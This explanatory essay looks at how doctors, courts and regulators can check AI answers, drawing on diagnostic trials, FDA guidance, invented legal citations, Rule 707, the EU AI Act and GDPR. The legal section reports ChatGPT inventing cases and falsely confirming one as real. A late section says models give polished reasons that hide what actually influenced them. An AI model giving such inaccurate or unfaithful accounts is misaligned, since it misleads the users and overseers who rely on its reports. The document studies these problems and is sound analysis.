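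Tests can check only part of what a program does. Suppose a model writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a programmer could test all 199 of those years without finding a mistake. It is wrong for 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years. Someone who knows the calendar rule would test those two years first. In a 10,000-line program, the programmer may not know which cases are likely to fail, and a model that wrote both the program and its tests can overlook the same case in both. A proof could cover every year, but someone would have to specify exactly what the program should do, and could get that wrong too.

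Users can't check a forecast in time to help them decide what to do. If a model gives a 70% chance that house prices will fall next year and they rise, the forecast wasn't necessarily bad, because 70% forecasts should fail three times in ten. Users can judge such forecasts only by comparing many of them with what happened, and by then they've already decided whether to sell. Some judgements can never be checked, such as which of two jobs would be better for someone, because nobody finds out how life would have gone in the job they turned down.

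Users can still check parts of these answers. They can look up the interest rates behind a house-price forecast and rerun the calculation, but they can't verify the weight the model gave to each factor. For that, they need the model's record on similar forecasts. A model released this autumn has no record on ten-year forecasts, and its developer will probably have replaced it and many of its successors before the first ones can be checked.

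## What do medicine, courts and regulators require before relying on such answers?

When doctors, judges and banks rely on a model's answer, they are usually making a decision that affects someone else. A rule for such cases could require that someone understands how the model works internally, that tests have shown how often it is right, or that a person can check each answer. Hardly any current rule requires understanding how the model works. Most rely on testing or human checks, and medical trials have shown how both can fail.

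### A good record on cases and a poor one with people

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as doctors discussing a patient. It starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it reaches a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that there were 304 of the very hard cases and 325 of the emergency cases.

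The comparison didn't include specialists, who would normally handle the hardest cases. Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model, since GPT-5 with a short prompt reached 78.9% by itself, as UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports. The patients were written files, and Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that when an emergency file didn't contain the answer to a question, the software could generate one. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. If the unreviewed records have errors at that rate, Microsoft scored both the system and the doctors against reference diagnoses that were wrong in nearly one case in five.

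An earlier trial gives a reason to worry about simulated patients in particular. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what the cause might be and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had to use one of three language models, while others could use whatever they liked, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

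| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model when it received the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned during a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named by the participant afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 percentage points were lost because the right condition never came up in the conversation. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. At least another 34 points were lost because people didn't take up a correct suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which a third were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. The group without an assigned model had 1.76 times the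 odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the group that had one. The two groups did about equally well at deciding what to do next.

Bean and colleagues also found that cheaper tests predicted this poorly. A model could answer more than 80% of the exam questions about a condition correctly while under 20% of its users succeeded. When another language model played the patient, the results were better than with people and only weakly related to them. The three models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss more than the second. Microsoft plans to have consenting patients in Boston talk to MAI-DxO directly, and those results will be better evidence of its usefulness than the 83%.

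Trained staff also have trouble judging when to trust a model. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 9,691 patients in Kenyan clinics, where a model commented on clinicians' notes as they wrote them. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the model, but the difference could have been due to chance. Experts then reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of those responses (716 minus the 82 other alerts) were to alerts rated safe and appropriate, so most of these clinicians probably trusted the model too little.

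### Following wrong advice

In other settings, clinicians trust the software too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

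The study didn't test a real product, and software that is wrong in 30% of cases might not last long in a hospital. But every participant had the mammogram and the training to read it, so they could have checked the suggestion. Often they either didn't or let it change what they saw. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more as an answer gets harder to verify. A human check would be most useful for those answers.

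### The FDA's test

Whether US law treats software as a medical device nevertheless depends partly on whether clinicians can check its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then doesn't regulate it as one. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's decision without replacing their judgement. Finally, it must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

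The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued in January, recommends that developers state which patients the software is for and what information it uses, summarise in plain language how they built and validated it, and describe the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should also show what is known about the particular patient and what is missing. The agency gives "AI/ML techniques" as an example of a general approach that a developer might summarise, but developers do not have to explain what happens inside the network.

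One example that passes is a program that lists treatments for kidney failure from published guidelines and shows how the patient matches the criteria for each, so a doctor can open the guideline and compare. Another program uses an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites to recommend follow-up after a mammogram. It fails despite the large training set because its maker hasn't disclosed exactly which information it takes from the patient's record, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

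Software that fails the test can still be sold, but it counts as a device, so the FDA can require evidence of safety and effectiveness first. In effect, a developer must either make the advice checkable or risk having to supply that evidence. Software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, always fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the advice. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined when a decision is urgent. Software meant to advise patients also fails the test because its advice reaches them without going through a professional, and the guidance adds little about such tools.

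For software that does count as a device, the agency is considering a "competency-based approach" to evaluation, loosely modelled on how clinicians qualify. It proposed this in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, as RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports. Developers would first test the system on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that this isn't even draft guidance. Given what Bean and colleagues found about exam questions, most of the evidence would have to come from the clinical stage.

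### Invented cases

Lawyers have filed a great many invented precedents, though anyone with a legal database can check one in a minute. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which made the problem famous in 2023, a New York lawyer submitted decisions that ChatGPT had made up. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered yes. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions worldwide that deal with material invented by AI. It had nearly 500 entries in October 2025 and has since passed 1,000. Many of the people responsible were representing themselves. The list includes only cases that somebody noticed and a court commented on, so the true number must be higher. We can't turn the count into an error rate without knowing how many filings used AI.

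Under Rule 11 of the US federal civil procedure rules, whoever signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its claims, regardless of how it was drafted. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that a federal committee considered adding a special certification for AI in October 2026, and that its staff advised against one because the existing rule gives courts what they need. Checking works well as a legal requirement because a lawyer can quickly get a definite answer on whether a cited case exists. Establishing whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument takes longer.

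### Evidence from a machine

Machine output can also be submitted to a court as evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the judge to consider whether a human expert's testimony is reliable, but a party might avoid this check by submitting a program's output without an expert. Under proposed Rule 707, if the output would count as expert testimony coming from a person, the party would have to show that it meets the conditions of Rule 702. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the evidence must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

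The drafting committee's example was an AI diagnostic report offered to prove that a doctor had missed something. If the report came from MAI-DxO, the system's 83% score on published cases would be some evidence that its method is reliable. The last condition is harder to meet, because the party would have to show that the system worked properly for this patient, who may be unlike the patients in a medical journal. A record on similar patients would help, and so would an expert who could go through the reasoning, but the party was trying to avoid using an expert. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) expects hearings to depend on error rates, validation studies and training data, so the proposal mainly requires a track record. If companies treat such information as a trade secret, their tools might be unusable in court.

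The proposed rule has stalled. The evidence committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Department of Justice opposed. After public comment, the committee above it sent the rule back for more study in June 2026. At a panel on 15 October, experts struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from the ordinary use of software. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, had suggested the term "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* now describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

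Opponents object to the proposal for different reasons. A trial lawyers' association fears that it would also apply to location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Others worry that only rich litigants could afford the technical experts. The Justice Department thinks that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence. If it doesn't, a party can now put a machine's conclusion before a jury by showing little more than that the conclusion is relevant and authentic.

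### A right to an explanation

European law comes closest to requiring an account of how a system reached its result. The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help judges research the law. Under Article 13, providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it may be dangerous. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, though people who know about this bias may still be affected by it.

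Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers significant decisions based on most kinds of high-risk AI system. Anyone whose health, safety or fundamental rights suffer from such a decision can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies even if an employee made the final decision.

These articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, EU lawmakers agreed an amendment that postpones Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86, which is in a different chapter, kept its original date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those were also postponed, so it's unclear how much anyone can use it before December 2027. None of the three articles helps a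 person who simply asks a chatbot a question.

The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check, and she wanted to know why.

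The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show them to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

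By this standard, publishing a model's weights would not count as an explanation. The word "actually" also rules out a merely plausible account of how such decisions are usually made.

### Could interpretability research meet these demands?

Most of the rules can be met without interpretability. The FDA's kidney program passes because a doctor can read a guideline, and a court hearing on error rates requires test results. Interpretability could help identify what determined a particular output. That includes the variables missing from the FDA's mammogram example, how a method was applied to the facts of a case under Rule 707, and the principles "actually applied" to a customer.

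Current interpretability methods aren't ready to meet these requirements. Most of Anthropic's attribution graphs gave no satisfying insight, even on prompts much simpler than a medical record or a loan file. A bank that uses another company's model over the internet can't draw such a graph, because it has no access to the model's activations. A customer would find a graph with hundreds of features no easier to understand than the formula the court rejected.

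The court's suggestion of varying the data is more practical, since it only requires rerunning the system. If a model refuses a loan at a monthly income of €1,800 and approves it at €2,200 with everything else the same, income affected the decision. With a language model, the bank would have to run each version many times, because the answers can vary. Changing one item at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the system refuses anyone who has either missed a payment or moved house recently, and the applicant has done both. Changing either item alone doesn't change the refusal, so neither seems to matter. The bank would find the rule only by changing both, and a loan file with 30 items has 435 pairs it could have to test.

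Asking the model for its reasons would be much easier, but models often leave out what influenced them, as the experiments with hints showed. A model might follow a colleague's mistaken note in the patient's record, yet give the doctor a sound argument based on the symptoms. That argument could make the doctor more confident without making the diagnosis any more likely to be right. Every chatbot will supply well-written reasons like these, and they could satisfy an official who only checks that an explanation exists.

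There is some evidence that explanations don't reliably stop people from trusting a model's wrong answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians, but biased answers removed much of the benefit, and adding the model's chain of thought didn't restore it. A participant in the study by Bean and colleagues justified a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

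The harm done by an unfaithful explanation depends on what the reader needs it for. A doctor deciding whether a treatment is right can use an argument that cites a guideline and two lab results, even if the model reached its answer another way, as long as the doctor checks those sources and confirms that the argument is correct. A customer who has been refused credit needs to know what actually counted against her. If the stated reason is her income but the real one is her address, she may spend a year earning more and be refused again, without knowing that she might have grounds to complain of discrimination.
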